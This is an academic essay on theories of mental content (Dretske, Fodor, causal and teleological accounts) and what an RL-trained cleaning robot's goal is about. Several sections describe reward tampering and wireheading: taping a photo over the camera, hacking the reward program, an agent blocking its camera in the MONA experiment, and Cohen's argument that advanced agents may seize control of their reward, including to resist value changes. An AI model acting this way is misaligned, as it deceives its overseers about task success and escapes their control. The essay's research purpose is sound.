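# Theories of mental content and what an AI system's goals are about

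## What it is for a goal to be about something

A theory of mental content tries to explain what makes a state inside a person, an animal or a machine stand for one thing rather than another. When someone thinks that blossoms are forming, the thought is about blossoms, but that isn't obvious from the pattern of neurons firing. Philosophers have tried to explain where this connection comes from since Franz Brentano revived the topic in 1874. Most of their examples are human beliefs or the perceptions of simple animals.

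The same question comes up for AI systems trained to carry out a task. Training may give such a system an inner state that works as a goal, in that it guides what the system does next. That goal might be about the task itself, the sensor reading engineers use to check the task, or the reward given after a good reading. The three usually occur together in training, so a system with an excellent record could have any of them as its goal.

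### Content and error

Content is what a representation is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether this belief is true depends on its content as well as the weather, since a belief that today is hot might have a different truth value on the same day. If the day is grey, the belief is false but still about sun. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and many of them treat the capacity for it as essential to genuine representation.

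It is hard for a theory of content to make room for error. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat in front of her. Small foxes are now among the causes of that state, so the theory implies that it means "cat or small fox" and that Joan has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. The related distance problem is how to determine which cause in the chain a state represents. Someone who sees a chair represents the chair and not the light coming off it, although the light is the nearer cause.

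### Beliefs have truth conditions, goals have fulfilment conditions

Beliefs and percepts are descriptive because they represent how things are, while desires and goals are directive because they represent how things are to be made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives. If the floor is dirty, "The floor is clean" is false, but "Clean the floor!" is merely unfulfilled, and the remedy is to change the floor rather than the sentence. So a belief has a truth condition, while a desire or goal has a fulfilment condition, the state of affairs that must hold for it to be realized.

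These conditions can be specific. The same entry gives the example of Nora, who desires tea, and distinguishes four outcomes. She could have a cup without drinking it, either soon or someday, or she could drink one, either soon or someday. Probably only drinking one soon would fulfill her desire. The entry calls a desire that has got its object "satisfied". This usage is common but can mislead, because satisfaction can also mean an event in the agent that ends the craving or reinforces the desire. If someone gives Nora a convincing substitute for tea, she may be satisfied in this second sense while her desire goes unfulfilled.

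A goal can be unfulfilled without being mistaken. The agent makes a mistake when it represents the goal as fulfilled and it is not, which requires a descriptive state. Some states may be both descriptive and directive; Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the teleological approach, calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations. More radically, *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, denies that desires are directive at all and holds that they have correctness conditions just as beliefs do, since they represent the adaptive value of the options. That would change how one classifies a goal, but arguably not the question about its content, since a state that represents a clean floor as valuable still has to be about a clean floor.

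### What reward does in training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system receives an observation and produces an action, and the next observation depends partly on that action. The policy is the rule that determines which action the system produces given its observations. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, which is determined by the network's weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. The reward signal is a number that the learning algorithm receives after each action and uses to adjust the weights. According to Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a researcher designs the reward signal to communicate what the system is to achieve.

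Value differs from reward in that it is the total reward expected from a state or action onward, usually with a discount for delay. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how an algorithm can learn such values, using a system that reached human-level play on Atari video games. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move the algorithm computes an error:

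R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The algorithm then moves the old estimate in the direction of the error. Suppose wiping a floor has an estimate of 1, fetching the mop has an estimate of 0 and brings no reward, and γ is 0.9. The error for fetching is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its estimate goes up even though no reward has ever followed it directly.

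It matters where R enters. The Atari network takes in pixels. The score goes into the error, and the error changes the weights. (If a game prints its score on the screen, the digits reach the network as pixels like any others, but the number that drives the update does not.) The separation is just as sharp in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In their simplest form the change in the weights θ is

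Δθ = α · R · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s)

where α is a step size and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. Reward scales the update. It is not part of s, so the network never receives it as an input, and once training stops the engineers can switch it off without altering a single step of the network's computation.

Turner (2022) builds on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations lead to it, and that these need not represent reward. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, which matters because designers can feed past rewards back to an agent as observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) do this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* when they model an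 agent that does not know its own reward function, since past rewards are then evidence about that function. A system can also learn about its reward indirectly, from traces that the reward leaves in its observations.

### The cleaning robot

Suppose a company trains a robot to clean floors. A clean floor (D) causes a camera reading of "clean" (S), which causes reward (R). The training algorithm uses R to adjust the robot's weights, but the robot does not receive R as an input. The robot's network contains an evaluator (G) that is active whenever S occurs. The robot also has a model that predicts the result of each available plan. G scores each predicted result, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest score.

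Training runs for 10,000 episodes. The floor is clean in half of them, and the camera registers every clean floor correctly. In another 100 episodes, there is dirt outside the camera's view.

| Kind of episode | Number | Clean floor (D) | "Clean" reading (S) | Reward (R) | G active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 5,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden dirt | 100 | no | yes | yes | yes |
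| Visible dirt | 4,900 | no | no | no | no |

When the camera reads "clean", the floor is clean about 98 percent of the time, and reward follows every time. How many errors the robot made depends on what G's activity represents. If it represents the floor as clean, it misrepresented the floor in 100 of the 10,000 episodes. If it represents the reading or the reward, it made no errors.

### Reference and fulfilment

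The question "What is the robot's goal about?" combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is what the concept in the goal refers to, which might be a clean floor, a camera reading or a reward. The second is what would fulfil the goal as a whole.

Human desires can be narrower than the concepts they involve. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue against the common assumption that someone who wants p has a desire that is fulfilled in exactly the circumstances where p is true. In their example, Millie wants to drink milk. Her concept of milk includes spoiled milk, but drinking spoiled milk would not give her what she wants.

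The gap is wider for the robot. Even if its concept refers only to clean floors, its goal could be that the floor be clean at the end of the episode, that it stay clean from now on, or that a dirty floor become clean as many times as possible. A robot with the third goal has reason to tip out the dustbin and start again. If every training episode began with one floor and ended with one reading, all three goals would have required much the same behaviour throughout training. So a theory that determines what "clean floor" refers to does not determine which of these goals the robot has, and a goal about the world may still not be the one the company intended.

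### Content without a verdict on minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives it its particular content, and notes that philosophers have tended to concentrate on the second. Neither question is about whether the robot has a mind, and both apply to things other than minds. Millikan's theory, for example, applies to the honeybee's waggle dance, whose angle and length map onto the direction and distance of nectar. One can ask whether a particular dance is accurate without taking a view on what it is like to be a bee.

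Something similar holds for agency. Butlin looks for the most basic difference between agents and everything else. Having a function is not enough to make something an agent, since the heart has a function but pursues no goal. An image classifier that learns to label pandas is not an agent either, because its labels don't affect which picture comes next. A system trained by reinforcement learning picks actions partly for the later rewards they make accessible, so Butlin counts it as a minimal agent and treats emotion and reflection as inessential. DeepMind (2022) gives a less demanding definition, under which a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves. The cleaning robot could meet either standard without an inner life.

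Galen Strawson would reject the separation, because he holds that a desire for anything requires consciousness. On his view, an unconscious robot has no desires in the proper sense. But G would still steer the robot, and somebody would still have to predict what it does when the camera image doesn't match the floor.

### Why it matters which goal the robot has

When the floor is dirty, the robot could mop it, tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, or break into the program that issues reward and set the reward to its maximum. If the robot's goal is D, only mopping achieves it, because the other two plans leave the floor dirty. If the goal is S, the photograph works as well as mopping and takes less effort. If the goal is R, all three plans work, and the break-in is probably the most reliable. Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the signal instead of on what the signal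 was meant to track.

Everitt and colleagues formalize this reasoning. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Tampering with the sensor and tampering with the reward program can both be instrumental goals for an agent that maximizes observed reward. In one of their examples, an agent that collects diamonds in a small grid gets the most observed reward by sticking fake diamonds onto its own camera's view.

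One proposed remedy is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it has covered its lens does not believe the task is complete, so covering it earns no reward. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately and if observations sometimes reveal the truth. The second condition matters for the cleaning robot. If the camera could never reveal the hidden dirt, training a model to predict camera readings does not push it to represent that dirt.

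*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the robot's situation. In its "Camera Dropbox" grid, an agent moves blocks while a camera feeds the reward function, and the intended behaviour is to score once, with one block. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that blocked the camera and then scored twice. This is good evidence that reward which depends on a sensor can reinforce tampering with the sensor, but weaker evidence about goals. The experiment used a table of estimated values and a small neural network, and a table that records which moves lead to reward need not have a goal about reward, or about anything.

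The problem is harder for an agent that treats reward as information about its goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealized agent of this kind "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". A large reward might mean that the designers were pleased by the state of the world, or that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation rules out the second reading. The cleaning robot does not observe R, so it receives no such message, but the same ambiguity arises one step earlier, between the floor and the camera reading.

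A robot whose goal is D has no reason to seize the signal for its own sake, but it might have reason to seize it as a means to D. In a comment that Turner quotes, Quintin Pope expects that an AI would probably try to control its reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Someone who saw only the seizure could not tell this robot from one whose goal is R, though the two would treat the floor very differently afterwards.

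Researchers disagree about which of these robots reinforcement learning tends to produce. Turner thinks reward will rarely be a trained agent's main aim, but according to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Either position requires a way to tell what G is about. The obvious first place to look is the training record, which contains 5,000 clean floors and 5,100 rewards.

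## Why correlation does not settle what a goal is about

The training record shows which things occur together. The simplest theory that derives content from such a record is the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Nobody accepts this theory, as Garson notes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, but its problem recurs in more refined theories.

The robot is in the same position as Joan, who mistook a small fox for a cat. Both clean floors and floors with hidden dirt activate G, so on the crude theory G represents that the floor is clean or has dirt only where the camera can't see it. That was true all 5,100 times. If a faulty chip activated G over a filthy floor, the theory would add "or the chip is faulty" to what G represents, and G would again be accurate.

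The theory also suits goals less well than beliefs. Nora usually wants tea when she hasn't got any, so tea doesn't cause her desire. Similarly, when the robot plans its work on a dirty floor, G gives a high score to a predicted clean floor that doesn't yet exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists a similar difficulty for thoughts in general, since the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is nearby. The training record covers only G's responses to actual readings, which are the cases most favorable to a causal theory.

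### The disjunction problem and the distance problem

The episodes with hidden dirt raise the disjunction problem. Clean floors and partly dirty floors activate G on different occasions, and a theory has to explain why G is about only the clean ones. The distance problem arises even when nothing goes wrong. A clean floor reflects light to the camera, the light produces a reading, and the reading activates G, so the floor and the reading both cause the same activity on the same occasion.

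A theory can solve the disjunction problem and still face the distance problem. Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes that operate under normal conditions fix content. Suppose normal conditions for the robot include a camera with a view of the whole floor. Hidden dirt is then no longer part of the content. But a "clean" reading still precedes every activation under normal conditions, just as, in good light, an image on the retina still comes between a dog and the thought of a dog. Choosing the reading as the content would solve the disjunction problem, since the reading was there all 5,100 times, but it would also mean that the robot never made a mistake.

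Always choosing the most distant cause fails too. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a doorbell. Someone pushes a button, which closes a circuit and rings the bell. The person inside hears the bell, not the button, even though the button is the more distant cause. The same rule would make G about the mopping that made the floor clean.

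Garson separates the distance problem from the dispute over which property a state attributes to its object. Philosophers who agree that a toad's visual state is about the worm in front of it still disagree about whether the state represents the worm as a worm, as food, or as something small and elongated that moves lengthwise. Similarly, a robot whose goal is about the floor, not its sensor reading, might represent the floor as shiny rather than clean.

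### Dretske's theory of indication

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from a connection that Dretske derived from the mathematical theory of information. The original definition referred to what the receiver already knows, and knowledge has content of its own, so Dretske's theory of content needed a version without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories gives that version. A state of type R indicates that a condition C obtains if and only if

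C does obtain, and P(C | R) = 1, given certain channel conditions.

Channel conditions are background facts that have to hold for one thing to indicate another. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on atmospheric pressure as well as temperature, so it indicates temperature only while the pressure stays constant. Someone who kept the temperature constant could use the same column as a pressure gauge.

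What G indicates in the robot depends heavily on these conditions. Without any condition about the camera's view, G indicates the reading but not the floor, because P(D | G) is 5,000/5,100, or about 0.98. If a full view counts as a channel condition, the 100 episodes in which G is active without D are excluded, and G indicates both. G does not indicate the floor alone in either case.

One could lower the probability required for a state to carry information. Dretske objected that a state might then carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the robot cleans three rooms. If its state makes it 0.98 probable that each room is clean, and errors are independent, the probability that all three are clean is about 0.94. The state would then carry the information that each room is clean, but not that all three are. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability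 and information* (1983), considered this a standard fact about probability and not an objection. The dispute hardly matters for the robot, because with a lower threshold its state would carry information about the floor but would still carry information about the reading as well.

Indication also can't be wrong, because a state indicates C only if C obtains. Dretske's early answer was that a learning period fixes what the state means. A teacher trains a learner to respond to dogs and not to foxes, and after training ends, any fox that triggers the state causes an error. Fodor replied that nobody can say when learning stops, and that a fox on the last day of training would have triggered the state too, so the learner could equally have learnt "fox or dog".

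The first complaint has little force in the robot's case, because its engineers know exactly when they stopped adjusting its weights. The second is more serious for the robot than for the child, because foxes actually appeared 100 times during the robot's training, and reward followed each time. Appealing to the company's intention that the robot learn "clean floor" would explain the content of the robot's state by the content of someone else's.

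### The bacteria and the bar magnet

By 1986 Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This makes room for error, because things sometimes fail to perform their functions. He tried the idea on bacteria that live without oxygen on the ocean floor and contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, in Scientific American, explains that the bacteria swim down towards the mud by following the earth's sloping magnetic field lines. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards instead, which kills them.

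Whether the bacteria made a mistake depends on how one describes the function of their magnetosomes. If that function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the magnetosomes misrepresented where it was, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly, even though the bacteria died. Since the bacteria find the sediment by following the field, natural selection that favoured indicating one also favoured indicating the other. Dretske, as quoted by Garson, found "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

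Real bacteria of this kind seem to sense oxygen as well as the magnetic field. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that they respond to high oxygen levels in the laboratory by swimming north in the Northern Hemisphere and south in the Southern. It also reports south-seeking bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere, which the field lines should lead away from the mud. Dretske's argument requires a creature with only one way to find what it needs, so a robot with one camera is arguably a better example. A photograph over its lens would mislead it as the bar magnet misleads the bacteria.

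### What the robot's numbers favour

A probability close to 1 might seem good enough to make G about the floor. But P(S | G) is exactly 1, so the reading does better. Mutual information gives the same ranking. It measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the floor the formula is

I(G; D) = H(D) − H(D | G)

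where H(D) is the uncertainty about the floor before one looks at G, and H(D | G) is what remains on average afterwards. The floor is clean in half the episodes, so H(D) is 1 bit. When G is inactive the floor is certainly dirty and no uncertainty remains. When G is active, which happens 51 percent of the time, there is still a 100 in 5,100 chance of dirt, which amounts to about 0.14 bits. The average is 0.51 × 0.14, or roughly 0.07, so G shares about 0.93 bits with the floor. It shares almost exactly 1 bit with the reading, because the two never come apart.

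A better training set would not reverse this. If the company removed the 100 episodes with hidden dirt, the floor and the reading would score equally on both measures. The floor can never score higher, because G receives information about it only through the reading. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the last link in such a chain cannot share more information with the first link than with a link in between.

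Reward ties with the reading on both measures, since the two also always occur together. A causal theory can at least distinguish them. The reading causes G's activity, but the reward that follows does not, because the robot never receives it as an input. Earlier rewards did shape G, but a theory about what activates a state doesn't cover how that state was formed.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the company adds a dust sensor. The camera now works only by day and the dust sensor only by night, and half the episodes take place at night. Each has the same error rate as the old camera, and a "clean" reading from either is enough to activate G and bring reward.

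| Robot | Candidate | Probability given G | Information shared with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Clean floor | 0.98 | 0.93 bits |
| Camera only | Camera reads "clean" | 1 | 1.00 bit |
| Camera and dust sensor | Clean floor | 0.98 | 0.93 bits |
| Camera and dust sensor | Camera reads "clean" | 0.50 | 0.31 bits |
| Camera and dust sensor | Dust sensor reads "clean" | 0.50 | 0.31 bits |
| Camera and dust sensor | Either sensor reads "clean" | 1 | 1.00 bit |

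With two sensors, the system's inner state correlates better with the floor being clean than with either sensor's reading alone, but it correlates better still with "the camera or the dust sensor reads 'clean'". Dretske recognized that a second route leaves this kind of disjunction. If the bacteria also had light sensors, their inner state could have the function of indicating magnetic north or reduced light. A third or fourth sensor would only add to the disjunction.

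His solution was to appeal to learning. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to recognize them by smell as well. At any given moment, only a limited number of stimuli can trigger the rat's snake state, but the rat can always learn new ones. The snake is the only thing that stays the same as the list of stimuli grows.

Barry Loewer disputed this solution in 1987, and Daniel Dennett and Karen Neander have since objected to parts of it. One objection is that it denies determinate content to innate perceptual systems, which seem able to get things wrong without having learnt any new routes. Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement in 1988, at least as a general one. Another objection is that the rat still has a complete list of triggers at each moment, so its state might mean one list on Monday and a longer one on Friday.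 Garson answers that the relevant mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, and that no mechanism in the rat has the function of responding to a particular list. This answers the objection about lists, but "a stimulus that learning has recruited" still describes stimuli, and a critic could offer it as the content.

Peter Schulte looks instead to perceptual constancy, the ability to respond in the same way to the same object while the stimulation varies. A toad responds alike to a distant object 1 cm high, whose retinal image spans 2 degrees, and to the same object close up, when the image spans 32 degrees. The object is present in every case, though no single retinal pattern is. To rule out the disjunction of all the patterns as the content, Schulte adds that a state's content must be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes.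 Garson thinks this rule is ad hoc and that constancy is only a special case of Dretske's many routes. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative faces an empirical problem and another about changing response functions.

Schulte's proposal also depends on evolutionary history. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar imagines a species with a capacity for constancy whose ancestors lived in only one kind of light. A single proximal state was present every time selection favoured the visual system, so the capacity doesn't help single out the distal object.

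The robot with one camera has a similar problem in any light. Its camera software might give a "clean" reading for very different patterns of pixels, in sun and in shade. That would rule out any single pattern as the content of G, but not the reading, which is present every time. The robot with two sensors does better. Schulte's rule favors the floor over the disjunction of readings because the floor is less disjunctive. This works only if the content must also be a cause of G, since reward is not disjunctive and also accompanies G every time.

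Dretske's solution works less well for the robot than for the rat. Once the engineers freeze its weights, the robot can't learn to connect new signals to G, so the set of signals is fixed. It can learn new ones during training, but reward determines which ones, and reward depends on the sensor readings. If the company added a microphone, training would tie sounds to G only insofar as they accompanied a "clean" reading. A rat that learns the wrong smell may meet the snake, whereas the robot's training responds to the floor only through a sensor.

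### An agent that tries to learn its own goal

The same asymmetry appears in the work of Cohen and colleagues, whose idealized agent learns about its goal from reward and can't tell the message from what it refers to. Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using terms from the philosophical problem of distal content. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Reward equals the number on the box under the distal model and the number the camera records under the proximal model.

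Both models fit every reward so far. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute only the proximal model, because the number on the box affects the reward only through the camera.

Up to this point, Cohen's argument rests on four assumptions: the agent forms hypotheses about the origin of reward at least as well as people do, it plans rationally under uncertainty and so recognizes the value of testing those hypotheses, it doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model, and it loses little by experimenting. Concluding that a preference for the signal would endanger people requires two more assumptions, that some course of action would let the agent seize permanent control of its reward and that a sufficiently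 advanced agent would beat the humans who tried to stop it.

Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" would probably be far simpler than any hypothesis about a computer on Earth, so the program would probably never test the alternative. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little to gain from experiments. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

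Another suggestion is to cover the box during training and press a button that cancels the reward, to show the agent that the paper doesn't count. But the proximal model still fits if it becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is the closed disjunction with an exception added. Cohen thinks enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for an agent to consider, and would like to see research on this.

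*Reward is not the optimization target* suggests a more basic reply, that a trained agent need not have any hypotheses about reward. Cohen answers that an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, whatever we call it, as evidence about what it should do, and that the agent can interfere with that observation. This seems right for agents that work out their task as they go, but it doesn't apply to the cleaning robot, whose task never changes and whose evaluator is already in place.

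### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

Cohen's agent is uncertain about its goal, but each of its hypotheses has a definite content. One is about a box and the other is about a camera, and the agent can work out what each predicts. Something must already make it the case that the first hypothesis is about the box, so the argument assumes that the hypotheses have content and does not explain how they get it.

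The robot could be in the opposite position. It may have no doubts about how to score a plan even though there is no fact about whether a high score stands for a clean floor or a "clean" reading. Balthazar calls a state's representation "determinate" when there is a fact of the matter about whether it represents one thing or another. An agent can reduce its uncertainty by experiment, but it can't discover which of two contents a state has if the state doesn't have one rather than the other.

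A design can therefore remove the uncertainty without resolving the indeterminacy. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend current-RF optimization, in which an agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by changing the function and doesn't need to guess what the function will turn out to be. But this doesn't settle whether the function is about floors or about readings.

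The engineers may not know what G is about even if there is a fact of the matter, and more tests or a look inside the network might then uncover it. If correlation alone fixed content, there would be nothing to uncover beyond the table of episodes, and nothing in the table supports the floor over other candidates. Fodor looked for the missing fact in how some of a state's causal connections depend on others.

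## Fodor's asymmetric dependence as a test of goals

A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses can. If horses could no longer cause that thought, cows in the dark couldn't either. But someone who learned to recognize cows in the dark would still think "horse" on seeing a horse. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence and took it to be what makes the thought about horses. *Naturalizing Meaning* (Rønning, 2008) compares it to the way riding a bicycle depends on having one, though people can have a bicycle without ever riding it.

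The theory uses facts that a training record leaves out, namely which connections would survive if another one broke.

### Fodor's conditions

Fodor first published the idea in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in "A Theory of Content" (1990). Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, sets out the 1990 version. In slightly plainer words, an inner symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
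2. Xs have actually caused some "X"s.
3. For every Y other than X, if Ys as such cause "X"s, their power to do so depends asymmetrically on the power of Xs to do so.

Fodor adds that the dependence must be synchronic, meaning that breaking the link between Xs and "X"s at some moment would have to break all the other links at the same moment.

The laws hold only other things being equal, like the generalizations of geology. The phrase "as such" (Fodor writes "qua Ys") specifies which property is causally responsible. A horse that is also the most expensive animal on the farm causes "horse" because it is a horse, not because of its price. Fodor offers the conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so a state that fails them might get its content in some other way. Boghossian quotes the further demand that such conditions be stated "in non-semantic and non-intentional terms", which rules out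 any appeal to what a speaker, or a company, meant a symbol to stand for.

Suppose a farmer sees horses by day and sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse at dusk. Horses regularly cause the farmer's "horse" symbol and have often done so, so the first two conditions are met. For the third, imagine that the symbol stopped responding to horses. A cow at dusk triggers it by looking like a horse, so it would stop responding to cows too. If the farmer instead put up brighter lights, cows would stop triggering the symbol but horses would still trigger it. The disjunctive property of being a horse or a cow in dim light also fails to qualify as the symbol's content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories. If the link between horses and the symbol were broken, neither horses nor cows in dim light would cause the symbol, but horses can still cause it after the disjunctive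 law has broken down.

This argument doesn't require normal conditions or a learning period. It also covers thoughts caused by other thoughts. In Rønning's example, someone thinking about old westerns starts to think about horses, with no horse in sight. The thought is still about horses, because westerns would not prompt it if horses could not. A symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it, which Fodor calls robustness. A theory of goals needs something similar, since a goal mostly guides behavior while its object is absent.

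### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that the dependence presupposes the meaning it should explain. A symbol in the brain is a pattern of chemical and electrical activity, and it is unclear why foxes can produce that pattern only because dogs can. A natural explanation is that the pattern means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but Fodor can't use this explanation because he needs the dependence to explain why the pattern means "dog".

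A defender can try to explain the dependence by appearance. Uslu reports an argument by Antony and Levine that cows on dark nights cause "horse" because they share visible properties with horses and may cast the same pattern of light on the retina. This explanation doesn't mention meaning, but it makes the shared appearance the cause of the symbol. A critic can then ask why the symbol isn't about that appearance, so a defender who avoids circularity may face the distance problem instead.

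Hilary Putnam raises a related doubt in *A Theory of Reference*, one of the Gifford Lectures. Fodor's theory requires that cats would still cause "cat" if pictures of cats did not. But if pictures stopped causing "cat", perhaps the most likely reason would be that most people no longer knew what cats look like, and then cats would stop causing it too. Putnam suggests Fodor could reply that a few biologists would still recognize cats, so cats would sometimes cause "cat". This reply works less well for "soldier", which people pretending to be soldiers also cause. If the pretenders stopped causing it, the most likely reason might be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would stop causing it as well. Fodor could describe a world where everyone always detects impostors, but that world is very unlike ours, and Putnam adds that the knowledge people have in it presupposes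 the ability to refer.

In a passage that Rønning quotes, Fodor holds that lawful relations between properties are more basic than facts about what would happen if something changed. One can know that such a relation holds without knowing which "what if" claims follow from it. This protects the theory from Putnam's examples but makes it much harder to test, because the only method anyone has offered for finding out which law depends on which is to break one, in imagination or in practice, and see whether the other still holds.

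Another objection concerns things nobody can tell apart. On an imagined planet, a liquid called XYZ looks and tastes exactly like water but isn't H₂O. Anyone from Earth would call it water, and XYZ's power to cause "water" seems to depend on H₂O's no more than H₂O's depends on XYZ's. Fodor replies that people intend to use "water" only for stuff of the same kind as their local samples, and that this intention makes the dependence asymmetric. The reply is plausible for English speakers but less useful for an inner state that comes before any intentions, since an intention has content that also needs explaining.

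Adams and Aizawa point out that a microelectrode, a drug or a blow to the head could set off the symbol for "cow" whether or not cows could. These causes violate the third condition, which covers every cause other than cows. Uslu considers the reply that these causes do depend on cows and finds no concrete evidence for it. A defender could restrict the condition to causes that work through the senses or through other thoughts, but would have to make that distinction without mentioning meaning. The problem arises easily in neural networks, because engineers can set the activity of any unit to any value.

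The requirement that Xs have actually caused some "X"s is a problem for "unicorn", because there are no unicorns. Fodor says that the property of being a unicorn can still have a lawful connection to the symbol. Lynne Rudder Baker replies, as Uslu reports it, with the example of a "shunicorn", a small horned zebra that looks just like a unicorn. Since neither animal exists, nothing makes it the case that shunicorns would cause "unicorn" only because unicorns would. A goal can have the same problem. If the robot aims to keep a floor clean for a year and no training episode lasted a year, then a floor kept clean for a year has never activated G. The Stanford entry mentions a solution for "unicorn", which is to build the complex representation from simpler ones for a horse and a horn. The robot's goal could likewise combine representations of a floor, cleanness and time. The theory would then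 apply to the concepts in the goal, and some account of how they combine would have to explain what fulfils it.

### Cutting the robot's connections

The company can break the robot's links, whereas philosophers have to imagine breaking the link between cows and "cow". The table shows what would activate G after each of several changes, with the weights otherwise frozen.

| Change | Clean floor activates G | Floor with hidden dirt activates G | "Clean" reading activates G |
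|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| Camera gets a view of the whole floor | yes | no | yes |
| New tiles always look dirty to the camera | no | no | yes |
| Network stops passing the reading to G | no | no | no |
| Company switches off reward | yes | yes | yes |

Fodor's theory handles the case of hidden dirt well. If the robot had a wider view, a floor with hidden dirt would no longer activate G, but a clean floor still would. If clean tiles looked different, neither floor would activate G, because a floor with hidden dirt activates G only by looking like a clean one. So G doesn't mean "clean or dirty out of view", and the robot can mistake a dirty floor for a clean one. This explanation of the dependence is also mechanical and doesn't mention what G means.

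However, the clean floor's effect on G depends on the reading's effect, just as hidden dirt's effect depends on the clean floor's. If the network stops passing the reading to G, clean floors no longer affect G. If the tiles change, clean floors also stop affecting G, but a "clean" reading still does, as a test with a photograph of the old floor would show. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, and G seems to be about the reading. Fodor uses the same reasoning to explain why the word "smoke" doesn't mean fire. If fires stopped producing smoke, people would still say "smoke" when they saw it, but if smoke stopped prompting the word, fires would no longer prompt it either.

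The reasoning also applies inside the network, because the reading affects G through several layers. The activity in the last layer is related to the reading in the same way that the reading is related to the floor, so by the same argument G would be about that layer. A similar chain runs from a dog to the thought of a dog, so the argument is poor evidence that the robot in particular has a goal about its sensor.

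Fodor can block the inference by requiring that meaning be robust. If A causes B and B causes C, he denies that C means B, because every C has a B among its causes, and C would be robust only if something other than B sometimes caused it. Rønning finds this hard to reconcile with the argument about smoke, which has much the same structure, and suggests that the difference is that many other things can prompt the word "smoke". If only the camera activates G, then G isn't robust with respect to the reading and so doesn't mean the reading. Nor does G mean "clean floor", because the floor's power to activate G depends on the reading's. In that case the theory doesn't determine what G means.

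But the robot also plans, and a predicted clean floor activates G even when the camera reads "dirty", so G has a cause other than an actual reading. It is unclear whether the prediction's ability to activate G depends on the reading's ability to do so. If the camera is unplugged, the robot can still score its predictions, which suggests that there is no such dependence. If G is instead retuned to ignore the "clean" pattern from any source, neither the reading nor the prediction can activate it. Both changes break the link between the reading and G, and Fodor's conditions don't determine which one counts.

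### When the floor has no single stand-in

Fodor gave two reasons for denying that his theory makes symbols mean sensory stimulations, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. Fodor's central idea is that no single pattern of sensory stimulation corresponds to a distal object. A dog can look, sound and smell many different ways, so if any one pattern stopped causing "dog", dogs would still cause it through the others.

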